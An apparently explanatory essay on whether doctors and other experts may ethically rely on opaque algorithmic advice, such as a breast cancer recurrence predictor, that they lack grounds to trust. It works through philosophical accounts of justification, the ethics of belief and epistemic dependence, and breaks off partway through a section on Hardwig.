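# Whether human experts may ethically rely on algorithmic advice they are not justified in trusting

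## What does it mean to rely on an algorithm without being justified in trusting it?

Algorithmic advice is the output of a computer system, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, that a professional considers when making a decision. Engineers build many of these systems by training them on large collections of past cases. The doctors, lawyers and scientists who use them usually cannot inspect how the system produced a particular output, and sometimes the engineers cannot either. Whether a professional may act on such advice is partly a question of epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly one of ethics, because the person harmed by a mistake is usually a patient, a client or a defendant. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, and most of its examples come from medicine.

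### The oncologist's case

A woman has had surgery for early-stage breast cancer, and her oncologist must decide whether to add chemotherapy to the hormone therapy she will receive anyway. Chemotherapy may prevent the cancer from returning, but if it is unlikely to return, she would suffer the toxicity for very little benefit. Doctors usually estimate the risk from the tumour's size and grade, the lymph nodes, and the patient's age and menopausal status, according to *Using AI in research to assess breast cancer recurrence risk* (2026), a page from the American cancer research group ECOG-ACRIN. They also use a 21-gene test that gives a score from 0 to 100.

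This oncologist can also consult a system that takes a scanned image of the tumour tissue and a few clinical facts and returns the result "high risk". She cannot see how it reached that result. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) builds an argument about medical knowledge around a similar case. The Week's *Breast cancer treatment* (2026) describes a real product of this kind, ArteraAI Breast, which sorts patients into low and high risk of the cancer spreading to other organs. Its developers reportedly trained it on data from more than 8,500 patients in clinical trials.

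The case has three variants.

In variant A, the system is reliable and the oncologist knows the evidence for that. The evidence might look like the results in Pharmacy Times' *AI Test Predicts Breast Cancer Recurrence Using Standard Pathology Slides* (2026). Researchers at New York University developed the test on 8,161 patients and then tried it on 3,502 patients from other groups, where it reached a C-index of about 0.71. This means that when it was known which of two patients relapsed first, the test had given that patient the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patients in the high-risk group relapsed at 3.63 times the rate of those in the low-risk group.

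In variant B, the oncologist has the same system and it performs equally well, but it arrived with a software update. She has seen no validation study, no colleague has vouched for it, and she has no record of its past predictions. She has no evidence against it either.

In variant C the system is unreliable, but the oncologist has misleading evidence that it is reliable. Suppose the vendor's report contains figures as impressive as those in variant A, but the developers obtained them by testing the system on the same patients they had used to train it, and the report conceals this. She has read the report carefully, and nothing in it could have alerted her to the problem.

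The variants separate three things that usually go together, namely the system's reliability, the oncologist's grounds for believing in it, and the truth of its output. Reliability is a property of the system that shows only over many patients, and it is the same in A and B. The oncologist's grounds are, as far as she can tell, as good in C as in A. Read as a prediction that this particular woman's cancer will return without chemotherapy, "high risk" could be false in A, since a C-index of 0.71 leaves plenty of room for error, and it could be true in C by luck. The oncologist may never find out whether it was true, because if she gives chemotherapy and the cancer stays away, she cannot tell whether the drugs prevented a relapse or there was never going to be one.

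### Reliance, deference and trust

A person relies on a system when they act on its output or let the output shape a decision, whatever they believe about the system. The oncologist relies on the prediction if she orders chemotherapy because of it, or if she was leaning against chemotherapy and the prediction leads her to offer it.

People can rely on an output they do not believe. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. An employee who met the target was relying on the tool even if she thought its prediction absurd.

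To defer to an algorithm is to adopt its output as one's own view because the algorithm produced it. The oncologist defers if she believes that her patient is at high risk because the system classified the patient that way, but not if the output only sends her back to the slides, where she finds her own reasons for the same conclusion. She may also defer without acting on her belief, for instance because the patient hears the risk and declines chemotherapy.

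Trust in a tool here means a settled disposition to rely on it without checking each output, for future patients as well as the current one. It does not imply that the tool has goodwill. This is close to the minimal definition that a panel of 18 specialists reached in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025): to trust a medical system is to give it discretionary power over a specific task. The panel added that whoever trusts is vulnerable to betrayal, though it is odd to think of software as betraying someone.

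Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for persons. Ferrario (2025) notes that philosophers writing about trust between people have converged on the idea that trust is reliance "plus an extra factor", for which they cite Annette Baier's 1986 work. Suppose a nurse notices that a consultant always arrives at eight and times the drug round accordingly. If the consultant comes late one morning, the nurse is inconvenienced but has no complaint. If the consultant had promised to be there at eight, the nurse could fairly feel let down. On many accounts, the extra factor is goodwill or a similar motive towards the person who trusts, and a prediction system has no motives.

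Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, objects that this argument applies expectations from human relationships to machines without showing that they belong there. The disagreement makes little difference in the oncologist's case, because her patient is no better off if a wrong prediction leaves the doctor disappointed instead of betrayed.

### Two kinds of justification

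A belief is epistemically justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it, which is different from the belief being true. Someone who picks a diagnosis by tossing a coin isn't justified in believing it, even if it turns out to be right.

There is an old dispute about what counts as good enough grounds for a belief, and *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) sets out two relevant answers. A belief is externally justified if it comes from a process that is sufficiently likely to produce true beliefs in the context at hand, even if the believer doesn't know or suspect that the process is reliable. A belief is internally justified only if the believer has access to grounds for it and could cite them if asked.

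| Variant | Is the system reliable? | What evidence does she have? | External justification | Internal justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Sound validation results | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| C | No | Misleading validation results | No | Yes |

So the phrase "not justified in trusting" is ambiguous. If only external justification matters, the belief is justified in B but not in C, and the reverse is true if only internal justification matters. Computational reliabilism, the view that evidence from outside an opaque system's workings can justify belief in its output, combines the two kinds of justification.

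The entries in the table need some qualification, because the process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output as well as the machine. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The oncologist in variant B therefore has external justification only if she interprets "high risk" correctly. If she takes it to mean that relapse is certain, she forms her belief unreliably even though the system is reliable.

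Variant A is also less secure than it looks. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a doctor in roughly this position does not *know* that her patient is at high risk, even with evidence that the system is reliable. The system might be malfunctioning, she cannot check its output, and the stakes are high, so if her belief is true, she has been lucky. Knowledge is a higher standard than justification, so one could accept their argument and still call her belief justified. But Ferrario points out that a system's accuracy and fairness can also degrade after its release, as treatments and patient populations change. An oncologist who keeps citing the original validation study could therefore move from A to something like C without any change in the evidence she has.

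People have already misplaced their trust in an algorithm on a large scale. Starke and colleagues discuss software from the health company Optum that American hospitals used in managing the care of more than 200 million patients. It was meant to identify patients who would need extra care, but it used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for need, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. Race was not among the inputs, and a hospital manager who learned this might well have been falsely reassured. They also describe the opposite mistake, "unwarranted distrust", in which people refuse to use a system they have good grounds to trust.

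### Opacity

In all three variants, the oncologist cannot see how the system reached its output. Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of this condition in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if she does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning all the steps that matter to how the result came about.

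By this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. A process that is opaque to the oncologist may be less opaque to an engineer, or to the oncologist herself after she studies it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes that it makes more sense to ask how opaque a process is to someone than whether it is opaque. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, by which a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given her nature, she could never know all the relevant elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

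The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew a different distinction, based on the causes of opacity, which *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) summarises. A system may be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because the user lacks the technical training to understand it, or because of the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it works. At least in principle, disclosure can cure secrecy, and someone qualified can interpret the system for users who lack training. Cofone argues that institutions often pass off secrecy as complexity. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to reveal about the nH Predict model, until a federal court ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed a denial, but about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed, which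 people could recognise as a sign of a problem without understanding the model's mathematics.

Opacity that comes from the nature of the system is harder to remove. Following Anders Søgaard, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes training opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal settings, from inference opacity, where they cannot say why a particular input leads to a particular output. The oncologist mainly faces inference opacity, since she wants to know why *this* slide came back as high risk. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning neither arises from the user's limitations nor lessens when those limitations are reduced. If the oncologist faces opacity of this kind, no amount of study would help her.

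An algorithm's opacity is different from a lack of justification for trusting it, though the two are easily confused. The system is equally opaque in variants A and B, but the oncologist has sound evidence of its reliability only in A. A transparent algorithm can also be a bad one, even if it is a scoring rule short enough to fit on an index card.

### Why the expert is a special case

People often follow algorithmic advice without anyone worrying about whether they are justified in trusting it. Someone who lets an app choose a film risks only a dull evening for herself. The oncologist's position differs in several ways.

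The expert is competent in the field the advice is about. She can interpret a pathology report, she has treated similar patients, and she may notice when a prediction fits badly with everything else she knows. People therefore expect more of her. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes the expectation in medicine that professionals who give a diagnosis should be able to set out the reasoning that led to it, or at least reconstruct it afterwards. Telling a patient "The system classed you as high risk" gives little of that reasoning.

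The oncologist also answers to the patient, who bears the risk of having chemotherapy or going without it and can usually learn about the system only through her doctor. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) examines when it is reasonable for a patient, a student or a regulator to accept what a human and a machine have produced together. A patient who hears a prediction from her oncologist presumably thinks the oncologist has some reason to believe it. In variant B the oncologist has no such reason, even though the system is good.

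Yet the expert is usually a layperson when it comes to the tool itself. Ferrario observes that a user about to make a decision cannot run thousands of security tests or examine the training data for bias, and must rely on certification by auditors and regulators instead. The same holds outside medicine. A police officer could use the rescue robot in Schmidt and Blatt's example to search a suspected bomb laboratory. The officer may know a great deal about explosives, but the robot's software may contain the work of hundreds of developers, and nobody can easily establish how well each of them tested it.

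Not knowing how a machine works does not by itself disqualify an expert from relying on it. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians use MRI scanners they could not fully explain, and that we still hold them responsible for how they use them. So if the oncologist in variant B is wrong to rely on the algorithm, it must be because she lacks something other than an explanation of how it works.

### The question in its exact form

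May an expert rely on an opaque system's output in a decision whose risks fall on someone else, when she is not justified in believing either that the output is correct or that the system is reliable? "May" here refers to ethical permission, which might differ from legal permission.

One view, the epistemic-justification condition, is that an expert may act on advice only if she is justified in believing it or in believing that its source is reliable. Durán and Jongsma endorse a version of this view when they write that "physicians require their beliefs to be epistemically justified before acting". They treat justification as necessary but not sufficient, since a doctor with a well-founded prediction must still weigh side effects and ask what the patient wants.

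Variant B is the hardest case for the condition. The patient receives the same treatment as in A, based on the same output from an equally good system, so anyone who thinks the oncologist acts wrongly must point to something other than the result. Variant C raises the opposite difficulty, because the oncologist has done her reading but her patient is still exposed to a bad system. The condition also has a gap, since it sets a standard for belief and reliance does not require belief. An oncologist in variant B might say that she has no idea whether the prediction is right but that, with so much at stake, she would rather treat than wait. Her reliance would then be like a bet, and it is not obvious that a bet needs the same grounds as a belief.

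## Is it wrong to act on unjustified advice that turns out to be good?

In variant B the oncologist has a reliable system but no evidence that it is reliable, and her patient gets the treatment that a better-informed doctor would have given. If the oncologist has done something wrong, the obvious candidate explanation is that she failed to meet the epistemic-justification condition. Durán and Jongsma state this condition strongly, writing that a physician is not morally justified in giving a treatment without "reliable knowledge that the treatment is likely to benefit the patient". Most of their ethical argument is about why a justified belief is not sufficient for acting, and they largely assume that it is necessary.

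### Why a justified belief is not enough

In Durán and Jongsma's example, an algorithm detects that a preterm baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics straight away. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because they accept the side effects of antibiotics only when the baby certainly has the infection. Both groups believe the same thing about the baby on the same grounds, and both would say they are putting safety first. But the physicians who treat early will give antibiotics to some babies who would never have fallen ill, and those who wait will see some infections they could have prevented.

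These invented figures illustrate the disagreement, assuming the antibiotics work. A physician who thinks a missed infection is nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics should treat whenever the risk of infection is above 10%. A colleague who thinks it is only three times as bad should wait until the risk passes 25%. If they agree that this baby's risk is 15%, the first should treat and the second should wait.

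The same figures cast doubt on the claim that justified belief is necessary. At a risk of 15%, the physician who gives antibiotics thinks the baby probably won't develop sepsis, so the drug is not "likely to benefit" this baby in the ordinary sense. Yet treating may well be right. Durán and Jongsma's condition is plausible only if it requires the physician to have a justified belief that the risk is high enough for the treatment to be worth giving.

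In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept that believing a diagnosis and deciding on a treatment need different justifications, but they doubt that medicine keeps the two separate. A diagnostic system may depend on someone's view of what counts as a "healthy" or "normal" body. If an opaque system recommends chemotherapy, the patient and her doctor cannot find out whether the recommendation rests on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. They may take the recommendation for a medical fact when someone else has already made part of their decision.

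How much this matters depends on the kind of output. "High risk of relapse" is closer to a plain prediction than "give chemotherapy", but whoever chose the cut-off between low and high risk still had to weigh treating too many women against treating too few. An oncologist could therefore have excellent grounds for believing that her patient is above the cut-off, but no grounds for believing that the cut-off suits that patient's priorities.

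Véliz and colleagues do not dispute that justification is necessary. In passing, they imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug because of a diagnosis from an algorithm "she is not justified in believing", and treat this as plainly worrying. Most readers will probably agree, but it is less clear whether they should still agree after learning that the diagnosis was correct.

### The decision-maker's point of view

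A good result makes unjustified reliance look harmless in retrospect. The philosopher Babushkina argues that we should judge reliance from the position of someone who has not yet decided. When people discuss responsibility for AI, they usually start with an actual or imagined harm and ask who is to blame. For someone who is still deciding, it is more urgent to work out how to prevent the harm. A person could be ready to take the blame for a bad outcome and still do nothing to prevent it.

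Babushkina describes a family that must decide whether to adopt an animal they cannot see. Their only information is the output of an image classifier, which gives a percentage for "dog". Its advertised success rate is high, but it actually detects snow, because every wolf in the images used to build it was standing in snow. If the animal is a dog, the adoption will go well, but the family can't appeal to that while they are deciding, because it is what they are trying to find out. They can only ask whether the output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If it isn't, they do not have enough information to choose, and adopting anyway leaves the outcome to luck. Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses such an output in a moral decision has a duty to evaluate it as a reason first, because other people are vulnerable to the result.

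Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly write in *Response to our reviewers* that a physician's responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it.

Babushkina also draws a stricter conclusion, that nobody should use AI in a decision without some additional way of checking the truth, since nothing guarantees that the classifier will be right about a new case. This standard is too strict, because blood tests and biopsies don't come with guarantees either. The example also makes strictness look harmless, because the family can leave the animal at the shelter. The oncologist has no such safe option, as withholding chemotherapy also puts her patient at risk. She still has a duty to ask how much the output is worth as evidence, which she apparently failed to do in variant B.

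### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known argument that a good outcome does not excuse bad grounds comes from the mathematician William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. In it, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship that is old and was not well built. People have suggested to him that she may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul, but he talks himself out of his doubts and the ship goes down. Clifford's verdict, reproduced in The Marginalian (2017), is that the owner's sincerity cannot help him, because "he had no right to believe" on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that if the ship had arrived safely, the owner "would not have been innocent, he would only have been not found out".

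That last remark is about a case like variant B, in which the grounds are bad and the outcome is good. The two cases differ in that the shipowner had warnings and suppressed them, whereas the oncologist has no evidence against her system. A closer parallel would be an owner who buys a ship, hears nothing bad about it, and fills it with passengers without having anyone inspect the hull. Most people would still think he had wronged the passengers, though perhaps less badly than Clifford's owner did.

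Clifford drew a very general principle from the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, he held that everyone is always obliged to have sufficient evidence for all their beliefs. The story doesn't support a principle that broad, and arguably it isn't really about belief. If the owner had silenced his doubts but paid for the overhaul anyway, there would have been little to complain about. If he had sent the ship out unrepaired while still believing she might sink, he would have been at least as guilty. His fault was that he risked other people's lives without having the ship inspected.

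On this reading, the oncologist's fault lies in her conduct, not her belief. She owed it to her patient to look into the system before relying on it, whatever she ended up believing. The reading also explains why she seems so much less at fault in variant C, where she did look into the system and the vendor deceived her.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has a theory of why the patient in particular is entitled to this. According to *Living with Uncertainty*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that people who owe us something because of their relationship to us must do what is most suitable for us given the evidence, and that we have a right not to be put at risk by their failure to do so. A doctor presumably has such a duty to her patient. The patient in variant B could then complain that she was wronged, even though she is well.

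A sceptic will reply that there was no extra risk, because the system was as good as the one in variant A. Zimmerman has to say that the relevant risk depends on the evidence available to the doctor. He accepts that this has startling consequences in other cases. For example, Brenda could be justified in killing Alf in self-defence even though he posed no threat, provided the evidence available to her indicated that he posed a grave one. Some readers will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

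### What is best and what one ought to do

The main argument against the condition is that the patient in variant B fares exactly as well as the patient in variant A. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, a view philosophers call objectivism, the oncologist acted rightly and her lack of evidence is irrelevant.

Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, tests objectivism on a driver who approaches a junction in the middle of the night. If she speeds through, she will get home in time to send an email that could save many people a lot of money. But there is a small chance that another car is coming and she won't see it, and the crash would probably kill someone. In fact no car is coming, so objectivists must say that speeding through is permissible, even though the driver has no way of knowing this.

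Mason also quotes a medical case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If B is the cure, prescribing it would have the best result, but Jill obviously ought to prescribe A, the one drug she knows is *not* the best.

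The objectively best act can therefore differ from what a doctor ought to do on her evidence. If Jill prescribed B and John recovered, her colleagues would still be horrified. Similarly, the good outcome in variant B doesn't show that the oncologist did what she ought to have done. Her alternative, comparable to drug A, was the usual clinical estimate of the risk, whose strengths and weaknesses she knew.

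The example does not persuade some objectivists. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insists that the right thing is to give the drug that would actually be best. Mason concedes that the example alone is not an argument, because people use "right" in more than one sense. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she might naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also mentions "divider" views, whose defenders accept both an objective and a non-objective sense of "right" and give neither priority.

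When we ask whether a doctor may rely on advice, the relevant sense of "wrong" is one she could apply while choosing. The rule "Rely on the systems that are in fact reliable" does not help an oncologist who can't tell whether her system is reliable. Basu, in *The Ethics of Belief*, a survey that shares its title with Clifford's essay, remarks that no special feeling accompanies true beliefs and that "no bell rings" when we avoid falsehood.

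Mason and Zimmerman both defend prospectivism, the view that the right act is the most reasonable choice given the limits of one's evidence. Mason judges this by what a reasonable person, rather than a perfectly rational one, would believe in the circumstances, while Zimmerman judges it by the evidence "available" to the person acting.

The verdict on variant B depends heavily on what counts as "available" evidence. Suppose the developers had published a sound validation study that the oncologist could have found in five minutes. If the study counts as available to her, the evidence supported relying on the system, and she did what she ought to have done without realising it. If only the evidence she has counts, she did not do what she ought to have done. Zimmerman admits he has "little to say by way of clarifying this crucial concept", which the reviewer regards as a serious drawback.

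### Wrong acts and blameworthy doctors

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether the person who did it deserves blame. In Zimmerman's version of Jackson's case, one drug would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that a second would be, and the available evidence favours a third. Zimmerman holds that she ought to give the third, because what she ought to do depends on the evidence. If she gives the drug she believes is best, she acts wrongly, but she may not be blameworthy, because blame depends on what she believes.

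On this view, the oncologist in variant C acted as she should have, and the system's poor quality is not her fault. In variant B, if the evidence she lacked doesn't count as available, she acted wrongly even though nobody was hurt. Whether she is also to blame depends on why she lacked it.

Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, compares two doctors who fail to cure a patient because they don't know how. One doesn't know because nobody has discovered a treatment yet, the other because he wasn't paying attention when it was taught in medical school. Only the inattentive doctor is culpable, because of his earlier failure to learn, which philosophers call a "benighting act".

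Zimmerman thinks culpable ignorance is much rarer than people suppose. He argues that blame for an ignorant act must trace back to something the person believed was wrong when they did it, and that most ignorance has no such origin. An oncologist who never thought of asking for a validation study would then be blameless, but one who knew she should ask and put it off would not be. This seems too lenient, since it most readily excuses people who never wonder whether they are doing their job properly. Mishra discusses William FitzPatrick's rival proposal that ignorance is culpable if it comes from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity, whether or not the person notices them.

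Mishra is more sympathetic to a test of whether the doctor could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which resembles the test courts apply in negligence cases. A physician is most clearly to blame if she was taught what she needs to believe about a system and how to reach those beliefs, but still gets them wrong. However, evaluating software is difficult for doctors because it is well outside their training, so they deserve less blame for misjudging it than for misjudging a drug. The oncologist in variant B could have noticed that she had seen no evidence about the software without evaluating it, so her excuse is weak on this test.

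### Acting without believing

The oncologist might reply that she never believed the prediction and only acted on it. The philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in work published around 1990. He held that believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do in a particular context, whether or not one feels it to be true. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while privately doubting it. The oncologist could accept "high risk" as a working premise and order chemotherapy while keeping an open mind about whether it was true.

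The epistemic-justification condition must cover acceptance as well as belief. Otherwise, a doctor could escape it by acting on the advice without deciding whether it was true, even though the patient would get the same drugs either way. Acceptance is also usually more voluntary than belief, so it is easier to hold people responsible for it. But the grounds for accepting advice can include more than evidence that it is true. They may also include how bad it would be to wait and what other guidance is available.

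In an emergency, waiting may be the worst option. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), the psychologist and philosopher William James argued against Clifford that people may sometimes believe beyond their evidence, when a choice is momentous and unavoidable and evidence cannot settle it. A doctor alone on a neonatal ward at night, with an alarm from an untested sepsis monitor, certainly faces a momentous and unavoidable choice. Evidence could settle whether the monitor works, but she can't collect it that night. She may have to act on the alarm, and it would be unfair to criticise her for not doing a validation study first. The hospital had months to test the monitor, so it doesn't have the same excuse. Neither does the oncologist, if she had time to ask for the evidence between the operation and the start of chemotherapy.

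Sometimes an expert has nothing better to go on, even when there is plenty of time. If doctors can do no better than chance at predicting which patients will respond to a drug, they seem to lose nothing by consulting a system of unknown quality, unless it is worse than chance. Babushkina grants that even asking a random person in the street can give *some* reason for a belief. Although such a weak reason is clearly not enough when the expert's own judgement is good, it may be enough when the expert has no other.

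### When does deferring beat her own judgement?

A simplified example, with invented figures, makes this comparison exact. An expert gives the right diagnosis in 75% of cases. She has a tool that is either good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or bad, in which case it is right 50% of the time. She can't tell which it is by looking at its outputs. Let *p* be the probability, on her evidence, that the tool is good. If she defers to it, her chance of being right is

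0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*.

This is greater than 0.75 only if *p* is greater than 0.625, so she should defer only if her evidence makes it more than 62.5% probable that the tool is good. If that probability is 50%, she would be right 70% of the time by deferring, which is worse than ignoring the tool. If it is 70%, she would be right 78% of the time, which is slightly better.

The threshold depends heavily on how good she is without the tool.

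| How often the expert is right on her own | How probable it must be that the tool is good |
|---|---|
| 50% | Above 0% |
| 60% | Above 25% |
| 75% | Above 62.5% |
| 85% | Above 87.5% |

So the same evidence could justify one doctor, but not her more experienced colleague, in deferring to an algorithm. For example, Mishra discusses a system for diagnosing childhood diseases that did better than junior doctors but worse than senior ones.

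The calculation looks like a replacement for the epistemic-justification condition. It doesn't require the expert to believe the tool's output, or even to believe outright that the tool is good. Deferring is the better choice at a 65% probability that the tool is good, even though there is still more than one chance in three that it is bad. The calculation also explains why having nothing better to go on matters, since the threshold falls to zero for an expert who does no better than chance.

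But the expert's evidence must support the 65% probability. If she picks that number because she likes the tool's interface, she has not shown that she may defer to the tool. She therefore still needs justification, but the calculation improves the condition. She must be justified in believing that relying on the tool is better for the person at risk than her other options, and she can be justified in believing this while having serious doubts about the tool.

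The oncologist in variant B still seems to fail this test, because she has no basis for a probability. Assuming a 50% chance because she has no evidence either way would be arbitrary. Mason describes a related case that Holly Smith devised. Harry, a doctor, has three possible treatments and knows the worst that each could do. One could deprive the patient of the use of a foot, another of the left hand, and the third of the right hand, which would be worst of all. He knows none of the probabilities. A colleague who does know them tells him that the treatment that endangers the foot is not the best choice, but doesn't tell him which of the others is. Harry might sensibly choose the treatment that endangers the foot anyway, because its worst outcome is the least bad.

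An expert with no idea how likely the tool is to be good could reason the same way. If the tool is bad, her own judgement will be right three-quarters of the time and the tool only half the time, so she should rely on her own judgement. Mason allows that this kind of caution may be morally appropriate when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group.

An expert who intends to defer as a general policy has a further reason for caution. With *p* at 70%, deferring gives her an average of 780 correct diagnoses per thousand, compared with 750 on her own. But the tool is either good for all thousand patients or bad for all of them, so she has a 70% chance of getting about 900 right and a 30% chance of getting about 500 right. A hospital might reasonably decide that an average gain of 30 correct diagnoses doesn't justify that risk.

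She could also find out more before deciding. Suppose that she can discover whether the tool is good before she relies on it. She would then defer if it was good and use her own judgement if it was bad, and with *p* at 70% her chance of being right would be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.855.

This is 7.5 percentage points better than deferring at once. So even an expert whose evidence puts her above the threshold should check first if checking takes little enough time and effort. This is probably the best explanation of what the oncologist did wrong in variant B. Even if relying on the system was a better bet than ignoring it, she could have done better than either by asking for the validation study before deciding. The shipowner's duty to inspect the ship in Clifford's example follows from the same reasoning and doesn't require a general rule about belief.

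The improvement may also benefit later patients. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly rates cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the system may overrate these patients' cancers for years, and unnecessary operations are hard to notice. A doctor who has asked what the system's predictions depend on has at least some chance of realising that the closure matters.

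### Do higher stakes require better evidence?

In the example, every mistake was equally bad. Many philosophers think an expert needs better evidence when a mistake would do more harm, but they disagree about why.

In 1953 the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that when scientists decide whether to accept a hypothesis, they must consider how serious a mistake would be as well as the evidence. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others.

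Keith DeRose's 1992 bank cases raise the issue for everyday knowledge. A couple drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay cheques and find a long queue. The husband remembers the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on it, it seems natural to say that he knows it will be open tomorrow. If they have just written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money in time, it seems natural to say that he doesn't know, even though his evidence is the same. DeRose took this to be a fact about how people use the word "know". Others have concluded that the stakes affect whether someone has knowledge or justification at all. Defenders of *moral encroachment* apply this to moral stakes. They would say that a validation study might justify the oncologist in believing "high risk" when forecasting staffing needs but not when deciding on chemotherapy.

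An example from Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, can serve as an argument for moral encroachment, although Heydari Fard aims it at Jackson's theory. A woman discovers that someone has stolen her watch. Of the six strangers in the room, one is African American. The example stipulates that African Americans commit 60% of the crimes in her country and that she knows this. She concludes that he is probably involved. Heydari Fard considers this conclusion rational by the standards of decision theory but still blameworthy, even if the woman never acts on it. One could argue that she needs more evidence because suspecting him wrongs him. But her reasoning may simply be bad. She can't infer how likely a member of a group is to steal from the group's share of all crimes without also knowing the group's size, and even then the statistic is poor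 evidence about a particular man.

Purists reply that justification depends only on evidence and other matters that bear on truth, and that stakes affect only what it is reasonable to do. The husband has equally good evidence about the bank in both versions of the story, but in one of them he ought to join the queue. The antibiotics and tool examples also fit this account well. The physicians who disagreed about antibiotics were equally justified in believing that the baby's risk was 15%. If the tool's mistakes are twice as harmful as the expert's own, perhaps because nobody notices them until later, the threshold rises from 62.5% to 93.75%, but her evidence about the tool does not change.

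Purists, who deny that stakes affect justification, can also avoid an odd result. If stakes did affect it, an oncologist who learned that chemotherapy was more toxic than she thought might no longer be justified in believing that her patient was at high risk, while a pathologist with the same evidence but no treatment to choose would still be justified.

Defenders of encroachment can answer that people rarely reason with exact probabilities. Once a doctor believes that her patient is at high risk, she tends to stop looking for evidence, so she should need more evidence to believe it when a mistake would hurt someone. This is a fair description of how people think, but a purist can accept it as advice about when to stop gathering evidence.

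The two sides will usually recommend the same conduct to the oncologist. Neither gives her a general reason to prefer her own judgement when the stakes are high, because her own mistakes would hurt the patient too. If every mistake, hers or the tool's, becomes twice as harmful, the threshold stays at 62.5%, but she can expect to prevent twice as much harm by checking the tool first.

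## Is an expert who defers to an algorithm like a layperson who defers to an expert?

An oncologist can read a validation study before relying on an algorithm, but she can't follow how the algorithm got from a slide to "high risk". Her patient is in much the same position with her, since he can't judge a pathology report, yet most people think it reasonable for him to accept her opinion. If a patient may defer to a doctor whose reasoning he can't assess, perhaps a doctor may defer to an algorithm on the same grounds.

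### Good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by noting that people believe many things without having the evidence for them. For instance, he believes that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction, a kind of early extra beat. He has no facts or arguments that would help establish this, but he has good reason to believe that someone else, such as a cardiologist, has them.

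Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational, even if the layperson has not done the tests, could never learn to do them, can't judge the results and may not understand how they support the diagnosis. Experts in a complex society know far more between them than any one person could learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig finds absurd.

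He also thinks laypeople who insist on working things out for themselves usually end up with worse beliefs. A patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the right training can tell whether it is good, and the patient may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to him. The patient can rationally refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He can also ask other doctors about the cardiologist, though he then relies on even more experts.

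Hardwig insists, however, that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a patient trusts her family doctor's opinion of a cardiologist, who trusts a colleague's reading of a scan. If the colleague never looked at the scan, nobody in the chain has grounds for the diagnosis, even if each of them carefully checked the next person's credentials.

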